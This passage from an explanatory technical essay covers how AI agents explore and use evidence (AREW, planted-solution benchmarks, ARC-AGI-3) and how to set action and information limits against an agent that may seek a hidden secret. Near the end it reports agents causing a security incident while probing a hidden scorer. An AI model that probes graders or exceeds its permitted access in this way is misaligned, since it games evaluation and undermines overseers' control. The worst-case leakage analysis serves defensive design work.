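Their remedy, AREW, changes how training distributes credit within an attempt without changing the reward. It labels each question as useful if the answer contained new evidence and as useless if it did not. It can also label each belief update by whether the agent's stated confidence moved towards the right answer, which the developer knows during training. It then adds λuₜ to the advantage of each step, where λ sets the strength of the correction and

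- uₜ = 1 / (number of useful steps) for a useful step;
- uₜ = −1 / (number of useless steps) for a useless one;
- uₜ = 0 if there is no label.

If one of four questions was useful, it gets +1 and the others get −⅓ each. These corrections add up to zero, so they shift credit from the less useful questions to the useful one without raising the total credit for the attempt. A bonus for information gain would instead change the reward itself.

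The table shows the average final score, out of 100, for Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) after ordinary PPO training and after PPO with both kinds of label. FloDial is a troubleshooting task in which the agent questions a user about a fault.

| Task | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, with AREW | Llama, ordinary | Llama, with AREW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes per question | 24.00 | 49.33 | 27.33 | 54.67 |
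| Preferences, three attributes per question | 18.33 | 80.33 | 11.00 | 77.67 |
| Preferences, all of six attributes | 32.03 | 44.47 | 6.00 | 54.65 |
| Preferences, all of eight attributes | 30.52 | 47.89 | 55.21 | 61.28 |
| MediQ | 50.50 | 61.25 | 63.50 | 70.75 |
| FloDial, easy | 37.33 | 41.00 | 24.33 | 44.33 |
| FloDial, hard | 21.33 | 42.33 | 31.00 | 49.00 |

Labelling only the questions usually helped less, but it also improved belief tracking, which would make sense if agents learn more easily from better evidence. The MediQ scores here don't match those in the "Unknown" test, so the two sets of figures are best not compared.

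The last two of the nine tasks come from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent repairs a telephone connection. In one version, a 7-billion-parameter agent works alone, and with AREW it earned more reward and made far fewer mistakes with its tools. In the other, a 14-billion-parameter agent can use its own tools or guide a simulated customer through the repair. Ordinary training taught it to leave more and more of the work to the customer, and it failed at repairs that only the agent could make. AREW raised its average reward from 0.20 to 0.50 over 70 training steps. In the version without a customer, however, the positive labels depended on whether the agent had just taken one of the actions in the benchmark's solution, so they gave it a hint about the answer as well as indicating that it had learned something.

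The labels don't have to be perfect. In theory, the benefit for action selection is proportional to 2 × accuracy − 1, so labels that are right 70% of the time give 40% of the full benefit, and random ones give none. The experiments fit this only loosely. When Zou and colleagues reversed labels at random in the three-attribute task, the score fell from 80.3 to 40.0 with 10% reversed, but only to 65.0 with 20%. With half reversed, the labels carried no information, yet the score was 30.3, compared with 18.3 for ordinary training. Because the results vary this much, the size of any single gain in the table is uncertain, although gains across two models and seven tasks are unlikely to be chance.

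### Finding the answer and not reading it

A failure to use evidence is easiest to see when the evidence is obvious. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions into the environments of three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench tests general work on the command line, and SWE-Bench tests fixing software bugs. In both, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the working directory. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, notes and calendars, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

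The researchers counted how often an agent came across the solution and how often it then acted on it, such as by opening the file. They ran each task ten times with three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that they trained further.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it read, ran or requested the solution |
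|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

Both columns give shares of all runs. When gpt-oss-120b found the solution on Terminal-Bench, it used it 46% of the time, and Command A did so about 63% of the time. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.5% of runs but called the command in only 0.5%. Planting the solution raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate by 11.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, but by only 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench.

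Opening the file is an epistemic action. The file's name is a first observation, and an agent that updated on it would look inside. The agent therefore fails at both halves of Zou and colleagues' split, because it doesn't update on what it has seen and so doesn't choose the obvious next observation.

An agent might also leave the file alone because it regards using it as cheating, which could explain some of the refusals but doesn't easily explain why the tools made a difference. When Engländer and colleagues gave agents a file-editing tool in addition to the command line, the agents solved more tasks but were less likely to use a solution they had found. This happened even with a version of Command A that had never encountered the tool during its further training. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor start editing by habit instead of examining their surroundings.

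More reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, where the share of discovered solutions it used rose from 18% with low reasoning effort to 37% with medium and 46% with high. On AppWorld, the share stayed near zero at every level.

Training on a narrow set of tasks had the opposite effect, making a model better at one way of working but less likely to try others. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of Command A on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with the solutions planted in the environment. The narrowly trained copy solved 44.2% of the tasks on a single attempt, compared with 34.5% for the other. But given ten attempts, it solved 65.8% of the tasks at least once, while the other solved 69.0%. It also used the planted solution at least once in 26.9% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for the other.

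### Exploring before there is a task

An agent can sometimes complete a task without finding out much about its environment. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removed the task and told language models to find out as much as possible about three text-based worlds in at most 100 steps. The worlds were a household, a simulated science laboratory, and a crafting game with hidden recipes. For each world, the researchers listed checkpoints, such as places to reach, objects to find and things that objects can do, and scored agents by the share of checkpoints they covered.

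| Model | Average coverage | Change in success when another agent used its notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training the Qwen models to complete tasks made them explore less, partly because Qwen2.5-7B learned to stop early. In the laboratory, it averaged 63 steps before training and 7 afterwards. Stopping early helps when the only reward is for finishing a task, but the habit carries over to settings with no task to finish.

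The last column shows how much each model's exploration helped a separate Qwen3-4B agent. Each model wrote notes summarizing what it had found, and the agent then attempted the tasks with those notes. Notes from the small models made the agent perform slightly worse because they covered too little and added distracting text, and the agent couldn't tell useful notes from useless ones.

Ye and colleagues then trained the small models on both activities, with one attempt at free exploration, rewarded for coverage, for every five attempts at a task. Qwen3-4B's average success was 77.2% after this training, up from 73.9% with task training alone, even when it had no time to explore before the task. When it did have that time, its success rose to 79.5%, while the model trained only on tasks fell slightly, to 73.5%.

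In failed attempts after task training alone, 63.4% of actions were repeats, 1.0% were information-seeking, and the agents never recovered from an error. In failed attempts after mixed training, repeats fell to 24.9%, information-seeking actions rose to 7.5%, and the agents recovered from 20.1% of errors.

The coverage reward depends on a list that someone has to prepare. This is easy in a simulated household, where a program can read off every object and room, but in an unfamiliar office network, the developer may not know what there is to find. The reward also gives the agent no reason to look for anything missing from the list.

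### What agents know after finishing

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, tested agents' knowledge directly. They built 30 text-based environments with up to 20 rooms, where locked doors and boxes block the way. Agents first attempted 224 tasks designed to involve visiting almost everything. The agents then answered 1,967 questions about where things were, how rooms connected, which key fitted which lock, and whether objects were open or locked.

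Task success was a poor guide to how accurately an agent answered the questions. GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks, 69%, but answered only 50% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, with its full history in context, completed 34% of tasks and answered 59% correctly.

Some of Qwen's higher score may come from the way answers are scored rather than from better knowledge of the rooms. If an agent never had the chance to learn a fact, the correct response to a question about it is that the question can't be answered. An agent that completes fewer tasks probably faces more of these questions, and it can get them right by admitting that it doesn't know.

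Agents did best on questions about locations, which they could often read from a single observation. They usually did worst on hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked, which they could learn only by trying to open it. GPT-5.1 answered 63% of location questions and 36% of property questions correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that too little exploration is the main obstacle. But an agent that never tried a box could still get credit by saying it didn't know, so wrong answers about properties must also come from agents that forgot what happened or guessed without evidence.

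Separate memory systems, which store selected facts outside the context window, mostly failed to help. GLM-4.6 completed 61% of tasks with its full history but between 39% and 51% with the three memory systems in the study, and its quiz scores fell too. The researchers suggest that these systems summarize events and lose the small details needed to map the environment.

### Asking for experiments

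Developers can also instruct an agent to gather information. In *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, Fang and Ke (2025) present InfoSeeker, a method that involves no training and prompts a language model to alternate between two steps. In the first, the model examines what has happened so far, then proposes and carries out tests of its own assumptions. In the second, it summarizes the results and plans the task.

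In the main example, a robot arm has a fault that adds the same offset to every command. If the offset is one unit to the right, a command to go to (3, 2) takes the arm to (4, 2). The agent can find the offset with one test move and then aim one unit to the left of its target. An agent that assumes the arm follows its commands exactly keeps revising its route without correcting for the offset.

The table gives the share of tasks completed within 100 steps when something about the environment was hidden or wrong. In each pair, the first figure is the best result among the four earlier methods, and the second is InfoSeeker's.

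| Hidden problem | Gemini Flash 2.0 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm has a constant offset | 6% → 80% | 12% → 22% |
| Mobile robot's controls are reversed | 18% → 46% | 8% → 44% |
| Paint tubes have wrong labels | 6% → 14% | 10% → 36% |
| Paint container is already dirty | 60% → 80% | 76% → 78% |
| One stack to build, starting inventory unknown | 22% → 62% | 20% → 34% |
| Several stacks to build, starting inventory unknown | 36% → 34% | 50% → 26% |

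Fang and Ke's headline gain of 74 percentage points came from using Gemini on the robot-arm task. With GPT-4o, the same prompts gained 10 points on that task, although they worked much better than earlier methods when the robot's controls were reversed. InfoSeeker did worse than the best earlier method at building several stacks. In that task, one inspection reveals the inventory, and the rest is a long planning problem that experiments do little to solve.

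The large gains on other tasks show that these models could already carry out and interpret a simple test but rarely did so unprompted. When Engländer and colleagues told agents to explore before acting, success on the three original benchmarks, without planted solutions, rose by a smaller amount, 2.6 points on average. The prompt that led agents to use the most planted solutions on Terminal-Bench also worked best on the ordinary version.

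### Rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must experiment to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

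The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each level it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. A model that needs 20% more actions scores 69% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking is free, but every action that changes the game counts, so a model that explores by trying everything gets almost no credit.

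Scores rose quickly over the next six months. They also depend heavily on the test set-up, mainly on what the model can remember between actions. The middle column of the table shows results from ARC Prize's official or standard set-up, and the right-hand column shows results from set-ups that retain the model's reasoning and condense long histories.

| Model | ARC Prize's standard set-up | Reasoning retained |
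|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March) | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9%, in ARC Prize's test |

The scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Alberto's newsletter *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The GPT-6 Astra scores are the latest verified results, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it selected. The other set-up preserved its internal reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra turned the games into short sets of logical rules and created its own shorthand to track the state.

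GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score had a similar cause. The official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action. An agent tested this way can see the result of an experiment but has no record of why it ran the experiment or what it expected. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports running the model with its reasoning retained and its history condensed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted that test set-ups may use general settings open to all customers, but not software built for the benchmark.

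High scores may also reflect practice with this type of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made the puzzles, thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

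### Which failures may not be general

The circular difficulty can affect any agent that learns from final reward alone and starts out weak at both looking and using what it sees. A large model may have learned both skills in earlier training, in which case it would start in the bottom row of the door table, where the same reward strengthens both.

Self-locking may be mostly a problem of small models, though size or general ability doesn't fully explain it. The agents that Zou and colleagues trained had 7 to 14 billion parameters. OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model that they tested without further training, scored 74.67 on MediQ, higher than any of their trained agents. But it scored only about 17 on the preference task with two attributes per question and about 21 on the one with three.

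Ye and colleagues found that exploration fell after task training, but they trained only models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 covered almost 90% of the checkpoints, although its developers had presumably trained it on many tasks, so task training doesn't always suppress exploration. A developer's training mix may be varied enough to prevent this. Fang and Ke's results come from older models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 2.0, and newer ones may run such tests without being prompted.

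The results with planted solutions are harder to dismiss, because models much larger than those in the training experiments failed to use them, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test the same ability. A player in an unexplained game knows it has to find out the rules, whereas an agent fixing software thinks it already knows how to proceed and has to notice that something unexpected has made its plan unnecessary. GPT-6 Astra's success at the games therefore doesn't show whether it would open the file containing a planted solution.

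A developer could check for self-locking in a large model by running the "Unknown" test before and after training and comparing the two drops in score. Outside researchers usually can't do this with commercial models because they can access only the finished version.

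## Setting action limits and information limits together

A hospital robot fetches supplies from a room with 16 lockers. One locker holds a controlled drug, with equal probability for each locker, and the other 15 hold the same ordinary supplies. The designers want to keep the robot from exposing the drug. A privacy team hides the drug's location from the robot, and a safety team lets it open only one locker per visit. The argument for letting the two teams work separately runs as follows:

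1. The privacy team tested the mask and found that the robot's observations reveal very little about where the drug is.
2. The safety team vetted each permitted action and found that it does little harm. Opening a locker, for example, exposes the drug only 1 time in 16, or 6.25%.
3. The robot will therefore stay both ignorant and harmless.

The conclusion can be false even if both findings are correct. The 6.25% figure applies to a robot that opens a locker at random, but a robot that knew where the drug was could expose it on every visit. The privacy team's finding applies to a robot that behaves as it did in the test, but the permitted actions may let it behave quite differently. Each team has relied on the other's limit without checking it.

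### What the separate tests miss

A mask test measures how much information the robot gains under the policy that produced the test data, and it may gain more under a different policy. Suppose one of the robot's queries to the stock system returns the drug's location. If the robot made that query on 1% of visits during the test, it gained an average of 0.04 bits per visit, out of the 4 bits needed to identify one locker in 16. With the same mask, a robot that makes the query on every visit gains all 4 bits. Collecting more data under the test policy would only make the 0.04-bit estimate more precise.

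The safety team would probably approve the query too, because the team looked for damage and a read-only query changes nothing in the room. The query does harm only by making it more dangerous to open a locker, which is also permitted.

Vetting actions one at a time also misses what they reveal together. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) describes an attacker who has ten anonymous hospital records and wants to find a particular patient's. The attacker can ask a truthful source for the patient's postcode, age and discharge date, and compare the answers with the records. The table shows the chance of picking the right record, calculated from the paper's data.

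| Questions permitted | Chance of picking the right record |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Postcode | 30% |
| Discharge date | 30% |
| Age | 60% |
| Postcode and discharge date | 40% |
| Age and discharge date | 70% |
| Postcode and age | 80% |
| All three | 80% |

Postcode and discharge date look equally revealing alone, but postcode reveals more than the date when combined with age. If the hospital banned questions about the date, or allowed only two questions per patient, it would gain no protection. Each of these questions reveals something alone, which might alert a reviewer. In the drawer example, however, neither turning the key nor pulling the handle revealed anything alone, although the two together identified the key.

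Boreale and Pampaloni also try a noisy source, which adds −1, 0 or 1 to the age at random. With one example strategy of two questions, the noise reduces the attacker's gain from 2.45 bits to 2.31. A tester who tried only that strategy would underestimate what an attacker can learn, because the best two-question strategy against the noisy source yields about 2.4 bits. Because the source draws new noise for each answer, an attacker who could repeat the question without limit would average the noise out and gain 2.92 bits, as much as from exact ages.

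### Noninterference and nondeducibility

Computer security researchers have long studied what one user of a system can find out about another. The strictest condition is noninterference, which requires that no information about one user's actions can reach the other. Mestel (2019) credits it to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*. The locker room would meet a version of this condition if the robot's observations didn't depend on where the drug was, whatever permitted actions it took.

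A weaker condition, nondeducibility on inputs, requires only that the observer can't work out what the secret-holding side has entered. Wittbold and Johnson showed that this is not always enough. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, present their counterexample as a short program that repeats three steps:

1. The program picks a bit x unpredictably and shows it to the secret-holding side.
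2. The secret-holding side replies with a bit y.
3. The program shows the observer x XOR y, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ.

The observer can't deduce y, because either value of y is consistent with what it sees. But suppose an insider wants to send the observer a secret bit z. The insider has seen x, so it can reply with y = x XOR z. The observer then sees

x XOR (x XOR z) = z

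and receives one secret bit per round, although it still can't work out any of the insider's replies.

Wittbold and Johnson therefore proposed a stronger condition, nondeducibility on strategies. A strategy here is the rule that the insider, who holds the secret, uses to choose each input based on what it has seen so far. A system meets the condition if the set of observation sequences the observer could see is the same whichever strategy the insider follows. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) uses a formal version in which each sequence includes the observer's own actions, so the condition also covers anything the observer might try.

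If x is a fair coin toss, the leakage measured in a test of this program would depend entirely on how the insider behaved. If the insider ignored x, the observer would see random bits and the measured leakage would be zero. With the other strategy, it would be one bit per round.

The condition is stricter than necessary when nothing hidden by the mask is trying to send a message, as with a drug in a locker. But if a second agent knows where the drug is and controls something the robot can observe, such as the corridor lights, the designer has to consider both agents' policies.

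Approving whole systems separately can also fail. Cassez and colleagues point out that two systems can each meet a nondeducibility condition and still form an insecure system when combined.

### Leakage when the agent chooses its questions

Nearly all useful agents must learn something about the hidden state to do their work, so designers often need to know how much an agent could learn. Researchers call this amount leakage. Boreale and Pampaloni define it as the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty over a whole sequence of queries. If uncertainty is measured by entropy, leakage is the information gain of the sequence.

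An average number of bits can hide a serious risk. Mestel repeats an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which a system reveals the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. If the secret is a random 128-bit key, the system leaks only 16 bits on average, leaving an average of 112 bits unknown. When one correct guess is enough to do harm, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, about one in eight here, is a better measure.

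Suppose the lockers are numbered 1 to 16, and the robot may ask the stock system whether the drug is in a locker numbered above t. The system always answers truthfully with yes or no. A privacy team could correctly report that no single question gives the robot, on average, more than 1 of the 4 bits it needs.

After k answers, the robot has one of at most 2ᵏ different records of yeses and noes. It has one best guess for each record, and each locker had a probability of 1/16 at the start, so

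chance of a correct guess ≤ 2ᵏ / 16

With four questions, the robot can be certain of the number. It first asks whether the number is above 8, then whether it is above 12 if the answer was yes or above 4 if it was no, and keeps halving the remaining range. With only three questions, it can be right at most half the time.

Four questions are enough only if the robot is allowed to ask the right ones. In every row of the table, each answer is still a truthful yes or no, and the percentage is the best possible chance of a correct guess.

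| What the robot may ask | After 3 questions | After 4 questions | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Above t?" for any t, choosing each question after the last answer | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| "Above t?" for any t, from a list fixed in advance | 25% | 31% | 100% |
| "Is it locker i?" for any i | 25% | 31% | 100% |
| "Above t?" for even t only, choosing each question after the last answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

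A leakage figure therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the permitted actions and the number of steps. It also depends on whether the agent can choose each question based on earlier answers. A tester who used a fixed list of four questions would report a 31% chance of a correct guess, but a robot that used each answer to choose the next question would always guess correctly.

The robot's method is a larger version of an example in Köpf and Basin's *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks*, in which an attacker looks for one of four keys. The attacker can identify any key with two questions by choosing the second after hearing the first answer, but any fixed pair of questions leaves two of the keys indistinguishable. Köpf and Basin were studying side channels, which are unintended signals such as the time a device takes to finish a calculation. In their simulations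 of small arithmetic circuits, one timing measurement didn't completely determine the secret key, but a second could reveal the rest. They therefore describe an attacker's remaining uncertainty as a function of the number of interactions. An agent with a clock also observes how long a system takes to reply, and a mask that censors only the text of the reply doesn't hide that time.

The advantage of choosing each action after seeing the result of the last can be much larger. Boreale and Pampaloni describe a row of envelopes, one of which contains a secret bit, while each of the others contains the number of the envelope that holds it. With 100 envelopes, an agent that uses what it reads in the first needs to open at most two. An agent that always opens the same two finds the bit only 2% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it is right 51% of the time.

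### A rule for setting the limits

A designer should measure leakage as the worst case over all the policies that the action limit allows:

L(A′, f, n) = max over all policies π that use only A′ of leakage(π, f, n)

Here A′ is the set of permitted actions, f is the mask and n is the number of steps. The designer approves or rejects A′, f and n together, and measures again if any of them changes. The formula includes n because a limit on each action may slow the agent down without stopping it, as a cap on inputs did in the motor example.

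Boreale and Pampaloni show how to calculate the worst case one step at a time. If Lₙ(b) is the most an agent with belief b can learn in n steps, and the query doesn't change the secret, then

Lₙ(b) = maxₐ { IG(b, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) · Lₙ₋₁(b′ₒ) }

with L₀ = 0. This is the equation for planning over beliefs, with information gain as the reward and no discount. The designer in effect solves the planning problem of an agent that cares about nothing except the secret. Boreale and Pampaloni assume that queries leave no trace. If actions also change the environment, the designer has to track the belief about the secret and the current state together.

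The designer can calculate the worst-case harm over the same policies. In the locker room, with free choice of t, the worst-case chance of exposing the drug is 6.25% with no questions, 50% with three and 100% with four. These figures already account for however the robot might use what it learns, so a designer who cares only about exposing the drug doesn't need a separate leakage figure. Leakage matters in its own right when the knowledge itself is harmful, as with a patient's medical record.

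Tightening a limit is less risky for secrecy than loosening it. If the designer removes a permitted action or censors the same observations further, the worst-case leakage can't rise, so the old figure is still an upper bound. The designer still has to measure the harm again, because the agent may have lost its only way of checking something. Loosening a limit can have a large effect even when the change looks small. For example, allowing a fourth question doubles the robot's chance of finding the drug.

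Actual leakage may be far below the worst case this rule assumes, because trained agents often fail to look for information or ignore what they find. Many of the agents in the previous section never opened a file that contained the solution to their task. But a measurement of one agent's behaviour applies only to that agent, and developers often retrain and replace their models. The worst case stays the same for a model that searches more, as long as its permitted actions, observations and time are unchanged.

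### The cost of computing the worst case

Boreale and Pampaloni's calculation builds a tree that branches at each step into every permitted action and every possible observation. In its simplest form, the number of nodes grows with

(number of actions × number of observations)ⁿ⁺¹

With 15 possible values of t and two answers, this is about 24 million for four questions and 18 quadrillion for ten. The locker problem is easy to solve by hand only because many branches lead to the same belief.

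Köpf and Basin also offer a greedy search, which needs less computation and always picks the question that leaves the least uncertainty after the next answer. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But a greedy search measures what one policy learns, so its result is a lower limit on the worst case, and it can prove that a pair of limits is unsafe but not that it is safe. The same applies if the designer trains an agent to find the secret, for example by rewarding it for correct guesses. If that agent fails, the secret may be well protected, or the agent may have failed because learning to look and learning to use what it sees depend on each other.

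For some systems, even one step is hard to analyse. Suppose a control panel has 30 switches, and an action sets all of them at once. The panel shows a hidden bit if the settings satisfy a certain logical formula, and 0 otherwise. To find out whether any of the more than a billion possible settings leaks the bit, the designer has to determine whether the formula can ever be true. Computer scientists know of no efficient general method for this. Boreale and Pampaloni use the same construction to prove that deciding whether leakage exceeds a threshold is NP-hard, even for a single query about a single bit.

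Checking for zero leakage can be just as hard. For finite-state systems, Cassez and colleagues prove that checking nondeducibility on inputs is PSPACE-complete, like Lee and Yannakakis's problem of finding a fixed distinguishing sequence. Checking nondeducibility on strategies is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the system.

Some useful questions take less computation to answer. Mestel proves that in deterministic systems where the side holding the secret keeps making new choices, worst-case leakage grows in proportion to either the number of steps or its logarithm, and that an efficient algorithm can determine which. A system that relays messages can leak one bit per step, or 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps. In another of Mestel's examples, the side holding the secret can choose only when to start using a shared resource and when to stop. This allows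 about 500,000 possibilities in 1,000 steps, or about 19 bits.

Mestel regards logarithmic growth as safe in some sense, but not appropriate in every situation. Four bits are enough to find the drug, so a designer protecting a small secret needs to know the actual number of bits for a given number of steps. Mestel leaves open how to calculate the growth for systems that involve chance.

A designer can also set an upper limit on leakage without searching through policies. If the agent receives one of m possible observations at each of n steps, then whatever it does,

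chance of a correct guess ≤ mⁿ · (highest initial probability)

This generalizes the locker room argument and also holds when observations are noisy. In a related result, Mestel shows that the number of different output sequences also limits how much an observer can improve its guess about anything else that depends on the hidden state, including secrets the designer didn't test. These limits are useful when the agent receives a few yes/no answers, but not when it reads pages of text, because m is then enormous.

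If queries don't change the environment and their answers aren't random, the designer can calculate what an agent would learn by making every permitted query once. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that no strategy reveals more. If the answers are noisy, making every permitted query n times reveals at least as much as any strategy of n steps. Both calculations may overstate what an agent could learn in a short time, but they don't require the designer to guess how the agent will choose its queries.

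### When separate design is sound

Two teams can still work separately by first agreeing on the largest set of actions the agent will ever have and the largest number of steps it will ever take. The privacy team measures the worst-case leakage within those limits. The safety team can then permit any smaller set of actions without consulting the privacy team, whose measurement already covers every policy that the smaller set allows. However, the mask may be stricter than the final set of actions requires.

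Separate design is also sound if the agent's actions don't affect what it can learn, as with the trolley on its track. Testing any policy then gives the same result as testing the worst one for the same number of steps.

Checking each query separately is enough to rule out leakage if queries change nothing and none of them reveals anything about the hidden state. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that some strategy can distinguish two secrets exactly when some single query can. The drawer example doesn't meet the first condition because turning the key changes the lock. The designer also has to consider the whole hidden state, not just the fact that matters. In the two-switch lock example, a reviewer who asked only what each look revealed about the lock would have approved both looks.

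For systems whose actions do leave traces, Cassez and colleagues describe a stricter condition called restrictiveness, which a program can check in polynomial time. The program tries to match states that look the same to the observer. If the observer takes the same action in two matched states, it must be able to lead to states that also match, whatever the secret-holding side does in each. A system with such a matching meets nondeducibility on strategies, but a system without one may still be secure, as an example from Cassez and colleagues shows. To apply the check to a fixed secret, such as the drug's location, the designer can treat the secret as an input entered at the start.

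The safety team can also ignore the mask if the permitted actions, alone and in combination, are harmless in every possible hidden state. A force limit that makes a robot arm too weak to injure anyone protects people whether or not the robot knows where they are. Opening a locker doesn't qualify, because whether that is safe depends on what is inside.

### Letting the agent check before it acts

An information limit can itself cause harm, because an agent that can't check the hidden state may do damage by mistake. The tiger agent runs this risk if it has to open a door without listening, and so does the robot if it has to open a locker to fetch supplies.

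How well the mask works depends on what the robot is trying to do. A careful robot avoids the drug if it can, but one with a faulty goal or a malicious instruction may look for it. The table compares three information limits, assuming the robot opens exactly one locker. The last column assumes a 10% chance that the robot is looking for the drug.

| What the robot can find out | Exposes the drug if it is looking for it | Exposes the drug if it is careful | Average |
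|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Whether the drug is in one locker of its choice | 12.5% | 0% | 1.25% |
| The drug's location | 100% | 0% | 10% |

Hiding everything is better than revealing the location only if the chance that the robot is looking for the drug is above 6.25%. Allowing one question is better than either at 10%, and remains better than hiding everything until that chance reaches 50%. A careful robot asks about one locker, opens it if it is safe, and opens any other if it isn't. It doesn't need a second question, but every extra question would help a robot that is looking for the drug. The best information limit therefore depends on the action limit, and the designer would have to work out the number of questions again if the robot could open several lockers per visit.

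These figures come from arithmetic about an imaginary room. In a real hospital, no one knows the probability that the robot has a bad goal, and exposing the drug by accident may do less harm than exposing it on purpose. A designer who believed accidental exposure was nearly harmless would have less reason to allow the check.

### Supplying a reading

The designer can do better still by telling the robot the number of one safe locker, so it doesn't need to ask. A careful robot opens that locker and never exposes the drug. A robot looking for the drug can rule out only that locker, so it finds the drug 1 time in 15 (6.7%), compared with 12.5% if it chooses its own question. With the same 10% chance of a bad goal, the average chance of exposing the drug falls to 0.67%. The designer should name the same locker on every visit while the drug stays where it is, because naming a different one each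 time would reveal the drug's location after 15 visits.

A supplied reading can also prevent harm from the probing itself. The walking app, for example, has less reason to send annoying surveys if it already has a good measure of its users' commitment. Boreale and Pampaloni's analysis shows that an observer learns nothing from further queries once it knows everything about the secret that its permitted queries could distinguish. If the designer supplies that much, the agent has no reason left to probe. The worst-case leakage from unlimited queries doesn't rise, because the agent could have found out the same information itself, but an agent that would never have probed does learn more.

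The reading has to be reliable, and the agent has to treat it as reliable, or the agent will still have reason to check it. Supplying only part of the information can make probing more attractive. For example, if the designer tells an agent the position of one of the two hidden switches, the agent only has to look at the other to learn whether the lock will open. An agent may also keep probing out of habit, so the designer still needs to limit harmful probes even when supplying a reading.

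Some facts have to stay hidden even though they affect the agent's reward, such as the answers to a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents were involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand a hidden scorer, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR. When a designer can't supply information that an agent has reason to look for, the worst-case figure matters most, because the agent's reward favours the policies that come closest to that figure.
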